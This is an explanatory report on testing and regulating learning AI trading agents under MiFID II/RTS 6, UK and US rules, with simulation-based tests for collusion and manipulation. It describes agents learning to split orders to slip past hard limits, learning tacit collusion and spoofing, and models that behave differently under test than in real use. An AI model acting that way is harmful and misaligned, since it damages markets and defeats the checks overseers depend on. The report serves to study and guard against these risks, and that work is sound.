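The lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred if the public would be unlikely to find out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a learning agent has already manipulated or colluded in a financial market, and a 10% chance that the public would know if it had. Hearing of no case should lower their 20% estimate only to about 18%. If they thought the public had a 90% chance of knowing, the estimate should fall to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but the 90% assumption is hard to defend for markets in which outsiders can't tell who is trading.

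Low adoption is better evidence that such behaviour is rare today, because learning agents can't collude in markets where they don't trade. It doesn't show that the behaviour would stay rare if more firms let learning agents choose their own orders.

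## What testing do the rules require, and does it fit a system that keeps learning?

EU and UK rules require firms to test a trading algorithm before they use it and again after any material change. US rules rely more on limits that block bad orders. All of these rules work best for programs that change only when somebody edits them. They are good at catching faulty code and oversized orders, but most of the required tests could not reveal a strategy that an agent has learned. An agent that learns online also keeps changing after the test, so the results may soon be out of date.

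### The EU's tests, one by one

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have resilient systems, suitable trading limits, and full testing and monitoring. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), known as RTS 6, sets out the details. ESMA (2026) explains in its supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading that the rules apply whenever a program sets the price, size or timing of an order, even if a trader approves each order. They do not apply to a program that only suggests trades for a person to carry out by hand.

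The broadest requirement in RTS 6 is that a firm's testing must ensure an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". This could cover emergent behaviour, but only if the firm has written down what it intends. If its only stated aim is profit, an agent that profits by keeping spreads wide has arguably done what the firm intended. The more specific requirements mostly deal with other problems.

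Conformance testing checks that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems. It catches faults such as misreading the exchange's data or sending orders in the wrong format. It could not reveal a learned strategy such as spoofing, because an agent that spoofs also has to place and cancel orders correctly.

Firms must also test for unintended behaviour and disorderly trading in an environment separate from their live systems. The separation keeps faulty code away from the market. Testing there could reveal a learned strategy if the environment included traders who react to the agent's orders, but RTS 6 does not specifically require such traders. Many tests instead replay recorded prices, and a test of that kind would have missed the manipulation that Mizuta's agent discovered.

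Controlled deployment means setting limits on an algorithm before its release, including how many assets it trades, how large its orders and positions are, and how many exchanges it uses. This catches faults that appear only in live trading, while the limits keep the damage small. It is less useful against manipulation because small orders barely move the price. An agent might behave well during the trial only because manipulation is not yet profitable. If it keeps learning after the firm raises the limits, it could discover that manipulation has become profitable.

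The annual stress test checks whether a firm's systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, but it reveals almost nothing about strategy. RTS 6 separately requires algorithms to keep working in stressed markets. A test of that requirement could show an agent selling heavily in a crash, but it could show whether the selling made the crash worse only if the test market reacted to the agent's orders.

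Every year, the firm must also review all its algorithms and controls. Its risk managers write a report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. Such a review might have found Knight Capital's Power Peg, which stayed in the code for nine years after Knight stopped using it. A review could also reveal a learned strategy if the reviewers compared the agent's current behaviour with last year's. But an agent that updates once a minute for eight and a half hours a day makes about 127,500 updates between annual reviews, assuming 250 trading days a year.

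### Limits on orders and the kill switch

Pre-trade controls check each order before it reaches the market. They include price collars, maximum order sizes and message limits, and they mainly catch errors. In May 2022, for example, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and Nordic share prices briefly crashed.

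The trader had been able to dismiss a screen of warnings. ESMA calls such a warning a soft block, and a block that a trader can't override a hard block. Its briefing says firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones as well.

A learning agent might get around a hard block. If the system blocks orders above 1,000 shares and the agent earns nothing from a blocked order, it may learn to send two orders of 600 instead of one of 1,200. ESMA expects firms to prevent this kind of slicing by checking running totals as well as single orders, and to count how often each control blocks an order. A falling count could mean that the agent has become safer or that it has learned where the limit is.

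A kill switch lets the firm cancel all its open orders immediately. RTS 6 also requires the firm to know which algorithm sent each order, so that it can stop the right one. The switch limits the damage from a runaway program, but it doesn't detect problems, so somebody has to notice one before using it. It also leaves the learned policy unchanged, so the same behaviour is likely to return if the firm restarts the agent without retraining it or restoring an earlier version.

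The monitoring rules in RTS 6 come closest to a test for learned strategies. Firms must monitor live trading, with alerts within five seconds of an unexpected event, and run an automated system that checks for signs of market manipulation. This system could catch an agent that has learned to spoof, if the agent's orders resemble spoofing by people. The manipulation rule does not mention tacit collusion, which may not be visible in one firm's orders.

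### When is a change material?

ESMA published its briefing in February 2026 partly because national supervisors were applying the rules differently. The briefing defines a material change as any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile or compliance of an algorithm, a trading system or a strategy. Firms must retest after such a change, and must record and approve it.

The briefing lists six kinds of change that should make a firm consider retesting: changes to the algorithm's decision rules, changes to the way it places orders, changes to its risk controls, changes to outside suppliers or data, use in a new market, and "retraining or modifying machine learning components". Retraining belongs on the list because it can change any order the model sends, even though nobody has edited a rule.

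Firms must retest after a material change, but for the changes on its list, ESMA says only that it is good practice to consider retesting. A firm could therefore claim that its monthly retraining was too minor to count as a material change. That would be hard to defend without evidence, because the definition covers any modification that *may* alter behaviour, and retraining is usually meant to alter it.

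ESMA warns that small changes can add up. For example, if an agent's average spread starts at 2 cents and each of 50 updates widens it by 1%, the final spread is 2 × 1.01⁵⁰ = 3.29 cents, which is 64% wider. A firm that retests only when a version differs from the previous one by 5% or more would not retest after any of these updates.

The firm would do better to compare each version with the last one it tested. The fifth update would then trigger a test, because the spread would be 5.1% wider. But if that version passed and became the new baseline, the same thing could happen ten times and leave the spread 64% wider. The firm therefore needs to keep the original version as a second baseline. If it limited the total change from the original to 10%, it would stop the agent at the tenth update.

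Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary of the briefing, similarly advises firms to assess the cumulative effect of their changes, which together may trigger the testing requirements. ESMA gives no figure for how much change triggers them, so each firm has to choose its own limit and defend it to its supervisor.

ESMA describes the briefing as a tool for making supervision more consistent. It is not binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it. But MiFID II and RTS 6 are binding, so a supervisor could use ESMA's reasoning to argue that a firm had broken those rules.

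Online learning fits badly with the rules on approval. RTS 6 requires a firm to have each material change to its trading software reviewed in advance, and to record who made the change and who approved it. If an agent updates its policy 10,000 times a day, no person makes those changes and nobody could review them one at a time. ESMA's definition depends on the algorithm's behaviour rather than its code, so a firm would have a weak defence if it argued that the software never changes, only the numbers in the agent's table.

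ESMA also says that algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. To do this, firms need more than a model they can read. Dou and colleagues identified their agents' punishments by disturbing the market rather than by reading the agents' tables.

### The UK

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017) contains the same tests, with small later amendments.

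The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, also expects firms not to split a significant change into smaller ones that get weaker tests (PRA, 2018). It says any variation of an algorithm, such as a regional version, should count as a new algorithm, with its own testing and approval. Applied literally to an agent that learns online, this would make every update a new algorithm, which no firm could manage.

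Other PRA expectations suit learning agents better. The testers must not have developed the code, and they must record any material differences between the test environment and the live one, such as simulated traders who never react. The PRA also expects risk managers to address the risk that several of a firm's trading partners use similar strategies. This is relevant to herding, although the aim is to protect the firm from its partners' losses.

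A separate PRA statement on model risk, in force since May 2024, covers banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA expects these banks to keep a list of their models, grade each one by risk and have independent staff validate it. The statement does not apply to the many high-frequency trading firms that are not banks.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined practice at ten firms that trade with their own money. Most had a clear definition of a material change, and some also looked for material changes that their staff had wrongly classed as minor. Many kept a list of their algorithms that described each one's intended behaviour, which testers can compare with its actual behaviour.

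Simulation testing varied more. Some firms invented stressful scenarios, some replayed past crises and some did both, but other firms' tests lacked sophistication. Some firms focused on whether the algorithm worked and left conduct, such as possible market abuse, mainly to surveillance after trading. Relying on later surveillance suits a learning agent poorly, because by then it may already have profited from the behaviour and learned to repeat it. The review created no new requirements. The FCA obtained formal commitments, called attestations, from two of the firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

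### The United States

The SEC's main rule here is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that reject orders above preset credit limits or outside reasonable limits on price and size. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC brought its first case under this rule against Knight Capital, which paid a $12 million penalty.

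The market access rule has no equivalent of RTS 6's list of tests for each algorithm, though FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, recommended testing in guidance from 2015. The rule would stop a learning agent from sending an enormous order by mistake, but, like other limits on orders, it would not detect collusion.

Banks also have guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, which had applied since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance on 17 April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The same reform withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

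The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to the consultancy Patomak in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A trader built on a language model would therefore fall outside it. A Q-learning trader is harder to classify because it generates no text but chooses its own actions. If regulators counted it as agentic, the guidance would exclude it while still covering models that only predict prices.

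KPMG (2026) explains that regulators will criticise a bank only when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, not merely for departing from the guidance. The regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, so the gap in the guidance may be temporary.

### Trading under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and puts strict duties on those it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not trading systems. A trading system may still have to meet transparency requirements if it interacts directly with people, which an agent sending orders to an exchange normally doesn't do. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review, so trading could be added later.

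So the Act's rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after release do not cover trading agents. A firm with an online learner has to rely on RTS 6, which does not mention AI.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Supporters of the present approach argue that rules should be technology-neutral, with the same duties applying whatever kind of program sends the order. A huge mistaken order does the same damage whether a neural network or a typing error caused it. Rules written for one technology can also go out of date quickly, and firms might avoid them by describing their systems differently. ESMA follows this approach by telling supervisors to look at AI through the existing annual review and compliance staff's existing duty to understand the firm's algorithms. FMSB's point that AI is usually one module in a supervised system also supports the approach.

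Critics think that general rules leave too much to firms and too little to public authorities. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the UK authorities' wait-and-see approach to AI in finance and called for AI-specific stress tests. Azzutti and colleagues want rules that cover an AI trading system throughout its life. Online learning supports their case, because RTS 6 is written for algorithms that change only when a person changes them. Its tests also cover one firm at a time, which makes them poorly suited to finding collusion.

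The critics are right about the gap, but supervisors could fill it without a rule that mentions AI. If an algorithm's orders are large enough to move prices, they could require the firm to test it against traders who react to those orders. Such tests would also help with fixed programs, which can interact badly without learning anything, as they did in the Flash Crash. Supervisors could also require firms to set limits in advance for any algorithm whose behaviour can change without anyone editing its code.

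### Options for agents that learn online

One option is to approve the learning process instead of each update, and to limit how far the agent may move from the version the firm tested. The AI Act similarly lets the developer of a high-risk system that keeps learning describe expected changes in advance, and those changes do not require a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts comparable plans for medical devices that use AI. The Nasdaq order type described earlier is also limited, because its learning model can change only how long orders wait.

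Such limits have to be simple, because a firm can't test every policy they allow. Suppose Dou and colleagues' agent could change its order in any two of its 3,100 situations. With 14 other order sizes to choose from in each, that would permit about 940 million policies. A limit on the spread, such as a maximum of three ticks, is easier to enforce and holds whichever policy the agent learns.

How the firm measures change also matters, because weighting each situation by how often it occurs could hide changes in rare ones. Suppose the agent learns to punish its rivals whenever the last price was the highest or lowest of the 31 possible prices. Its orders would change in 200 of the 3,100 situations, or 6.5%. But if such prices come up only once in a thousand periods, the weighted change would be 0.1%, and the firm might not notice it. The firm should therefore check rare situations separately.

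A firm could also let the agent keep learning and retest it when its behaviour changes by more than a set amount. To measure the change, the firm could run a frozen copy of the tested version on the same market data, without letting it trade. If only the learning version quotes wider spreads, the firm can stop the learning, switch to the tested version and investigate.

This allows more learning than a strict limit does, but the new behaviour reaches the market before the firm reacts. The comparison can also miss a strategy that hasn't been triggered yet. An agent that always quotes three ticks looks the same as one that quotes three ticks but would start a price war if a rival undercut it. To tell them apart, the firm would have to test a copy of the agent in invented situations, including an undercut, and record what it does.

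The third option is to let the agent learn only offline, through periodic retraining. This fits the present rules best, because each version has a date, a test and a person who approved it. However, the agent adapts more slowly. If testing and approval take three days, the agent that trades on Friday can't have learned from anything that happened after Monday.

Learning offline does not prevent emergent behaviour either. An agent trained in a simulator can learn to collude before its first real trade, or learn over several retrainings how other traders respond to its orders. For a language-model agent, the firm would also have to freeze the agent's notes or test them as part of each new version.

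Offline learning is the easiest of the three to defend under RTS 6, and a firm would need a good reason to choose anything else for an agent that can move prices. Online learning is more reasonable when the agent adjusts one setting within a narrow range and the firm has tested both ends of that range. Even then, the value of the tests depends on how closely the simulated market matches the real one.

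## How can an agent be tested in a simulated market before it trades?

A firm can test a trading agent by placing it in a simulated market where the other traders respond to its orders, then disturbing that market and recording how the agent and the other traders react. This can reveal collusion or manipulation that checks on individual orders would miss. But these tests are better at finding a bad strategy than at ruling one out, because the results depend on how the simulated traders behave and how many situations the firm tries.

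### Why recorded prices are not enough

The cheapest test replays a day's recorded orders and lets the agent trade against them. The software can calculate whether each of the agent's orders would have found a buyer or seller, but the other traders' orders stay the same whatever the agent does.

In the earlier example of spoofing, a large sell order led other traders to lower the ask from $10.02 to $10.00, which saved the agent $20 on 1,000 shares. In a replay, the ask would stay at $10.02 because those traders never saw the order. An agent that already knew how to spoof would gain nothing by it, and one still learning would have no reason to start.

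Replay can also hide collusion. In the earlier example, two market makers, A and B, each earn $14,000 a day at a spread of three ticks. If A undercuts B, it earns $18,000 that day, but B then responds and A's profit falls to $10,000 a day. In a replay, B would keep quoting three ticks, so A would appear to earn $18,000 every day. An agent trained this way would learn to undercut and would look competitive in the test, but it might learn to keep the three-tick spread if it traded against a rival that responded.

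Replay is still good at finding bugs, and its data contain real crashes and odd events that a simulator's designer might not think of. Tucker Balch and colleagues compared replay with interactive simulation in 2019 and concluded that each can hide flaws that the other exposes. With interactive simulation, nobody can be sure the artificial market is realistic.

### How an interactive simulator works

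ABIDES, which David Byrd, Maria Hybinette and Balch introduced in 2019, is a widely used open-source simulator of this kind. Its exchange program keeps a limit order book, and it can run tens of thousands of trading agents at once. A central program queues events in time order, measured in billionths of a second. When an agent's turn comes, it might request current prices from the exchange. The request and the reply each take some time to arrive, as on a real network. If the agent then sends an order, the exchange matches it or adds it to the book, and the other agents receive the updated market data when they next request it.

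Most of the agents are background traders with simple rules. Some trade at random, some buy when the price is below their own rough estimate of the asset's value, some follow trends, and some make markets. The tester adds the agent being examined to this group. Because the background traders check the current price and the order book before they act, a large or misleading order can change what they do.

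This detail takes computing time. Suppose a computer needs one minute to simulate a trading day of 6.5 hours, and the agent makes one decision a second, or 23,400 a day. At that speed, the shortest of Dou and colleagues' training runs, at 20 million periods, would take about 14 hours, and the longest, at 50 billion, about four years. Newer simulators such as JAX-LOB, which Sascha Frey and colleagues released in 2023, speed this up by running thousands of order books at once on graphics chips. A firm can also save time by searching for bad strategies in a very simple market, then checking whether they still work in a detailed one.

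### Calibration and realism

Calibration means adjusting the background traders until the simulated market resembles a real one. The tester chooses some statistics, such as the average spread and the volatility, and looks for the mix of traders that comes closest to the real values. A common measure of distance is

D = sum of [(simulated value − real value) / typical variation]²

Suppose the real spread averages 2 ticks and typically varies by 0.2, and daily volatility averages 1% and typically varies by 0.1 percentage points. One mix of traders produces a spread of 2.2 ticks and volatility of 1.3%, so D = 1² + 3² = 10. Another produces 2.4 ticks and 1.1%, so D = 2² + 1² = 5, which is a better fit.

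The tester should then check statistics that were not used in the calibration, preferably on data from another period. Real markets share some well-known regularities. Very large price moves are more common than a normal distribution would predict, volatile days tend to follow volatile days, and the direction of the last price move is little help in predicting the next. In 2019 Svitlana Vyetrenko and colleagues collected regularities like these into a set of realism checks for simulated order books.

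Passing such checks isn't enough, because very different markets can produce the same statistics. One simulated market might have many trend-followers, and market makers with plenty of money to trade against them. Another might have few trend-followers, and market makers with less money. Both could have a volatility of 1%, but a scheme that exploits trend-followers might make money in only one of them. If ten mixes of traders fit the data about equally well, the tester should run the agent in all ten and report the worst result.

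A better check for this purpose is whether the simulated market responds realistically when somebody disturbs it. In real markets, the price effect of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. A tester can send orders of different sizes into the simulator and compare their price effects with this pattern. A tester can also check the simulator against a past change in market rules. From 2016 to 2018, US regulators raised the tick size from one cent to five for the shares of about 1,200 smaller companies. A simulator calibrated to trading before that change should roughly predict what happened to spreads after it.

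### Benchmarks and training runs

The test programme described here combines methods from the experiments in earlier sections and is not an official standard. The first step is to calculate the competitive profit and the cartel profit, which are the benchmarks needed to calculate the profit gain. In the earlier example of two speculators, these were $6.40 and $7.20, so a profit of $6.88 is a profit gain of 0.6.

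Neither benchmark has a simple formula in a detailed simulator, so the tester has to compute both. Friedrich et al. (2024), in *Collusion of Reinforcement Learning-Based Pricing Algorithms in Episodic Markets*, describe an efficient numerical method for doing this in markets for goods with a fixed supply and a sell-by date, such as airline tickets. In a trading simulator, one way to estimate the competitive benchmark is to retrain each agent in turn against frozen copies of the others until none can improve its profit. The tester can estimate the cartel benchmark by training one program that controls all the agents and maximises their joint profit. Both results are approximations, and small errors matter. If the tester put the competitive profit in the example at $6.60 instead of $6.40, the profit gain would appear to be 0.47 instead of 0.6.

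Even the list of actions the agents can choose from can distort the result. In the 2020 pricing experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, sellers had only 15 prices to choose from. The researchers calculate that rounding the competitive price up to the next available one would by itself produce a profit gain of nearly 12%. The tester therefore needs a control run in which collusion is impossible. If that run still shows strong collusion, something is wrong with the test. When Calvano and colleagues made their sellers care much less about future profit, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, close to what rounding alone would produce.

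The tester then has to train the agent many times from different random seeds. If a harmful strategy emerges in 5% of training runs, ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time, and the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A high average profit can also hide large differences between runs. In nearly a quarter of Calvano and colleagues' 1,000 runs, the sellers ended up alternating between two sets of prices, and in another 12% they went through longer cycles. The extra runs show what the training process tends to produce, but the firm also has to test the particular agent it plans to use.

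### Varying the market

Agents that collude with the partners they trained with may not collude with agents from other training runs. The tester should pair agents from different runs, and try them against rivals that use other algorithms, rivals that always compete and rivals that frequently undercut. If profits fall to the competitive level with every new partner, the risk of collusion is lower, unless competing firms buy the same trained agent from one supplier.

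Noise and learning speed each need to be tested at several settings, because increasing either one can have different effects at different levels. Dou and colleagues found high profits when noise was low and again when it was high, so a test run only at a medium level would have missed them. The algorithm matters too. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) used agents that also learn to model the behaviour of others, and reports that slightly more complex algorithms can overcome common doubts about whether collusion is feasible in real settings. A test that finds no collusion with a basic Q-learning agent therefore shouldn't reassure a firm that uses a more advanced algorithm.

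Testing every combination of three levels of noise, three learning speeds and four kinds of rival, with 59 seeds each, takes 2,124 training runs. A firm with limited computing power could run a few seeds for every combination, then use its remaining capacity on the combinations where profits look suspicious.

To look for manipulation, the tester has to include traders whom the agent could exploit, such as trend-followers or traders who lower their prices when they see a large sell order. Starting with none and adding them gradually until the agent begins to manipulate is more informative than including many at once, which would almost guarantee a bad result. Suppose trend-followers are estimated to make up between 5% and 20% of trading in the real market. If manipulation begins when they make up 15% of simulated trading, the firm can't dismiss the risk, but it has less to worry about if manipulation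 begins only at 60%.

The tester should also add a program designed to manipulate the simulated market and check whether the test's alarms detect it. If they detect it on only half the days when it manipulates, a lack of alarms is much weaker evidence that the agent being tested isn't manipulating.

A tester can also compare a learning agent with a frozen copy in a simulator, as described earlier for live trading. Both can trade for a simulated year in identical markets with the same random numbers. The tester can also save the learning copy at the end of every simulated month and test each saved version to see when any new behaviour appeared.

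### The forced-deviation test, step by step

The forced-deviation test checks whether an agent would lose by competing harder, and whether its rivals' reactions are the reason. It has five steps:

1. Let the agents trade until their behaviour is stable, then stop them learning and copy the whole market.
2. Leave one copy alone. In the other, force one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period, while its rivals follow their learned policies.
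3. Hand control back to the agent's own policy and let both copies run for perhaps 20 more periods, using the same random numbers.
4. Record every agent's actions and profits in both copies, and count later profits at the agents' own discount factor.
5. Repeat with other agents, other starting points and deviations of other sizes.

In one possible run, the two speculators from earlier trade an asset worth $12.40 in every period. The price is $10 plus ten cents for every unit the two buy in total. Each agent can see the last price and remembers its own last order, so it can work out how much its rival bought.

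| Period | A's order | B's order | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: before the deviation | 6 | 6 | $11.20 | $7.20 | $7.20 |
| 1: tester forces A to buy 8 | 8 | 6 | $11.40 | $8.00 | $6.00 |
| 2: punishment | 8 | 8 | $11.60 | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| 3: partial return | 7 | 7 | $11.40 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| 4: cooperation again | 6 | 6 | $11.20 | $7.20 | $7.20 |

In the undisturbed copy, A earns $7.20 in every period. The deviation gains it 80 cents in period 1, then costs it 80 cents in period 2 and 20 cents in period 3. If A values a dollar next period at 95 cents today, the total is 0.80 − 0.76 − 0.18, a loss of 14 cents. If both agents had gone back to buying 6 units in period 2, A would have kept its 80-cent gain. B's reaction therefore makes the deviation unprofitable. The slow return to 6 units also matters, because without the loss in period 3 A would have gained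 4 cents.

B's larger order in period 2 is also hard to explain as an ordinary adjustment. If B cared only about its profit in the current period, it would order 9 units when A buys 6 and 8 units when A buys 8, so it would buy less when A bought more. Instead, B raises its order from 6 units to 8. The test is therefore easier to interpret for traders who choose quantities than for sellers who set prices, because even a competitive seller will partly follow a rival's price cut.

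Using the same random numbers in both copies greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose random price moves make A's total profit vary by about $5 from run to run. To measure a difference of 14 cents to within 14 cents, with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 9,800 runs of each copy if their random numbers are unrelated. If sharing random numbers makes the two copies' profits 99% correlated, about 98 pairs of runs are enough.

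Calvano and colleagues ran this test on pricing programs and found a similar pattern. In more than 95% of cases, the rival's reaction made the price cut unprofitable, and the program that made the cut lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average. When both programs had settled on a price of 1.78 and the researchers forced one to charge less, the other dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the cut. In most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods and both returned to their old prices. After a small cut, both programs went below the forced price before recovering. The researchers argue that a system that merely drifted back to its resting point would not overshoot.

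### What does a punishment prove?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) distinguish genuine collusion, in which punishment sustains high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the programs are missing a chance to earn more. They argue that researchers can use the forced-deviation test to distinguish the two.

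Their evidence comes from comparing random exploration with optimistic initialisation, which starts every entry in the Q-table far too high. Each action then earns less than its entry predicted, which lowers the entry and leads the program to try another action. The researchers put two programs in a market where each unit cost 1 to make and customers would pay up to 2. Without memory the programs couldn't punish each other, so they should have competed. With random exploration, they nearly always ended up charging about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With optimistic initialisation they charged much more, but when the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other did not punish it. Programs that explored at random, remembered the last prices and gave enough weight to future profits also charged high prices, and they did punish cuts.

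*On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that the programs also start price wars after a rival *raises* its price. A seller in a cartel would have no obvious reason to punish this, since it gains customers when a rival charges more. The programs could even settle on outcomes worse than competition and punish any move away from them. In a reply to an earlier version of the paper, Calvano and colleagues argued that this is still genuine collusion, because some textbook punishment strategies also react to price rises, but they admitted it is puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error.

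In a conference abstract, Lambin argues that high prices come from the programs learning at the same time, and that the programs' apparent punishments are spurious. He says misreading these punishments has led to misguided policy recommendations.

Both sides have a point. The test can show that competing harder against a particular rival is unprofitable, which matters to customers whether the rival is punishing a cheat or reacting to anything unusual. But it can't show how the agents arrived at their behaviour, and the best remedy may depend on that. If Lambin is right about simultaneous learning, having firms update their agents at different times might do more good than trying to remove the punishments.

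The dispute also suggests two improvements to the test. First, a tester should force generous deviations as well. In the speculators' market, A could buy 5 units instead of 6, which lowers its own profit to $6.50 and raises B's to $7.80. If B then buys 8 units, it is reacting to a change in the market rather than specifically to cheating. Dou and colleagues' speculators did something similar when they traded aggressively after an unexpected order from the noise trader. Second, since agents can punish moves away from a bad outcome, the tester should call the behaviour collusion only when profits are also above the competitive benchmark.

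The tester also has to watch the agent that deviated, not only its rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that pricing algorithms can keep prices high through "self-punishment", with strategies that don't depend on the rival's actions. Checking whether an agent takes its rivals' prices as an input would therefore miss some cases.

### How much is a clean result worth?

Suppose a firm runs its agent through 300 independent simulated days and finds no manipulation. If the agent manipulates on a fraction p of days, the chance of 300 clean days is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the agent manipulates on no more than about 1% of days. At that upper limit, the agent would manipulate on an average of about 2.5 days in a 250-day trading year, and would have a 92% chance of manipulating at least once.

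The upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of clean days. To lower the limit to one day in ten years, or one in 2,500, the firm would need about 7,500 clean days. Simulating a day takes little compute, so that may be feasible, but the calculation depends on assumptions that are easily violated.

The most important assumption is independence. If the firm trains ten agents and runs each for 30 days, it has 300 days of testing but only ten training runs. Whether an agent manipulates may depend mostly on what it learned in training, in which case its 30 days largely repeat one another. If none of the ten agents manipulates, the upper limit on the share of training runs that produce a manipulator is 26%.

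The limit also holds only if the test catches every case. If its alarms detect only half of the manipulative days, the limit doubles to 2%. The test is also weaker for rare conditions. Suppose manipulation is profitable only on very volatile days, which make up one day in 50. Then 300 days include about six such days, and six clean days are consistent with manipulation on up to 39% of volatile days. The tester should therefore simulate many more volatile days than a normal year contains and report their results separately.

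Even a very low limit applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, and only in a market like the simulated one. If the agent learns online, the test must also cover the learning process, by letting many copies learn for a simulated year and counting how many go wrong.

### The central banks' herding simulations

*Agent based modeling at central banks* describes how central banks already use agent-based models, which simulate many individual decision-makers, to study households, financial institutions and the effects of policy. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is now building such a model for trading agents with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. The BIS launched the work, called Project Logos, through its Innovation Hub in June 2026.

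BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will put agents built on large language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market. Researchers will compare the agents' decisions with those of fund managers that follow fixed rules, under controlled conditions. They will study how the language-model agents interpret information, divide their money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to a poster for the project, they will also study whether the agents amplify stress and which interventions might change their behaviour.

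The main concern is herding, because even a modest tendency to trade alike can matter. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, told MPs in a letter that the Bank's testing would focus on herding that could make a sell-off worse (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Suppose 50 funds each buy or sell about $1 million on a typical day. If their decisions are unrelated, most of the trades cancel out, typically leaving a net total of about $7 million. If the correlation between any two funds is 0.2, the typical net total rises to about $23 million. Testers can measure what raises that correlation by varying one feature of the simulated agents at a time, such as the underlying model or the data they receive.

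Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, says the work can also explore possible remedies, including giving agents objectives that take account of public policy, and market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A simulator is well suited to testing these remedies, since it would be irresponsible to cause a meltdown in a real market to test them.

Project Logos does not seem to have published any results, and Business Quarter described it as still under way in late November 2026. The closest evidence is the ECB fund experiment described earlier, in which Q-learning agents rushed to redeem together while copies of one language model disagreed. Logos should add to that by having agents make repeated decisions in a market. But it concerns how funds divide their money, so it probably won't reveal much about spoofing or market makers who keep their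 spreads wide.

The Bank of England might also use a broader exercise, its system-wide exploratory scenario, in which it asks banks, insurers and funds how they would respond to an imagined shock, then examines the combined effect. According to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next round, but the Bank had not decided. Such an exercise could capture how people would step in when their agents went wrong, which a simulation containing only programs leaves out.

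### Would the agent behave the same way in a real market?

External validity is the question of whether behaviour in the laboratory carries over to the outside world. Goldstein sees little cause for concern about this with AI agents, because "they do not know the difference between the two".

Citing the UK's AI Security Institute, Breeden suggests that future models may be harder to assess and control, because some already behave differently in tests than in real use. She was speaking about AI models in general, not the Q-learning agents in Goldstein's experiments.

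Goldstein is mostly right about basic Q-learning agents. Such an agent's orders depend only on its table and the situation it observes, so the same inputs produce the same order in a simulator and on an exchange. But a tester can accidentally leave out inputs that the agent will receive in the real market. Suppose the simulator never sends the agent news, the real market sends it news every few minutes, and the agent's table has separate rows for situations with and without news. If the firm penalises manipulation during simulated training, the penalties will lower only the entries for situations without news. The agent could then behave well in every test and still manipulate the real market, even though it has no concept of a test.

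A language-model agent may also recognise a test from the wording of its instructions or from made-up companies and prices. The tester can check for this by running the agent in the same market with three versions of the instructions, which describe the market as real, describe it as a simulation, or don't specify. If the agent behaves well only when told that the market is a simulation, the other runs are a better guide to how it would trade in a real market. If it behaves the same way in all three versions, that is mildly reassuring, but it may still have recognised the test from some other clue.

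Results for one language model also don't carry over to another. In later rounds of the Alpha Arena contest, eight models traded US technology shares. In the round where they could see their rivals' performance, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt, according to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. A firm that switches to another model, or to a new version of the same one, should expect to repeat its tests.

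The larger problem is that the real market has different traders in it, so an agent may follow exactly the same policy there as in the simulation and still produce different results. Goldstein's argument doesn't address this. In his own experiments with Dou and Ji, changing the amount of noise or the number of information-insensitive investors was enough to change whether the agents punished one another. A tester has to estimate both of these features of the real market.

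Simple simulations may exaggerate the danger, because they give a few agents a stable market and millions of periods in which to learn. They may also understate it if real agents are more capable, or real traders easier to mislead, than the simulated ones. A firm can reduce these errors by calibrating its simulator to the market where the agent will trade and comparing the simulator's predictions with the results of a small live trial.

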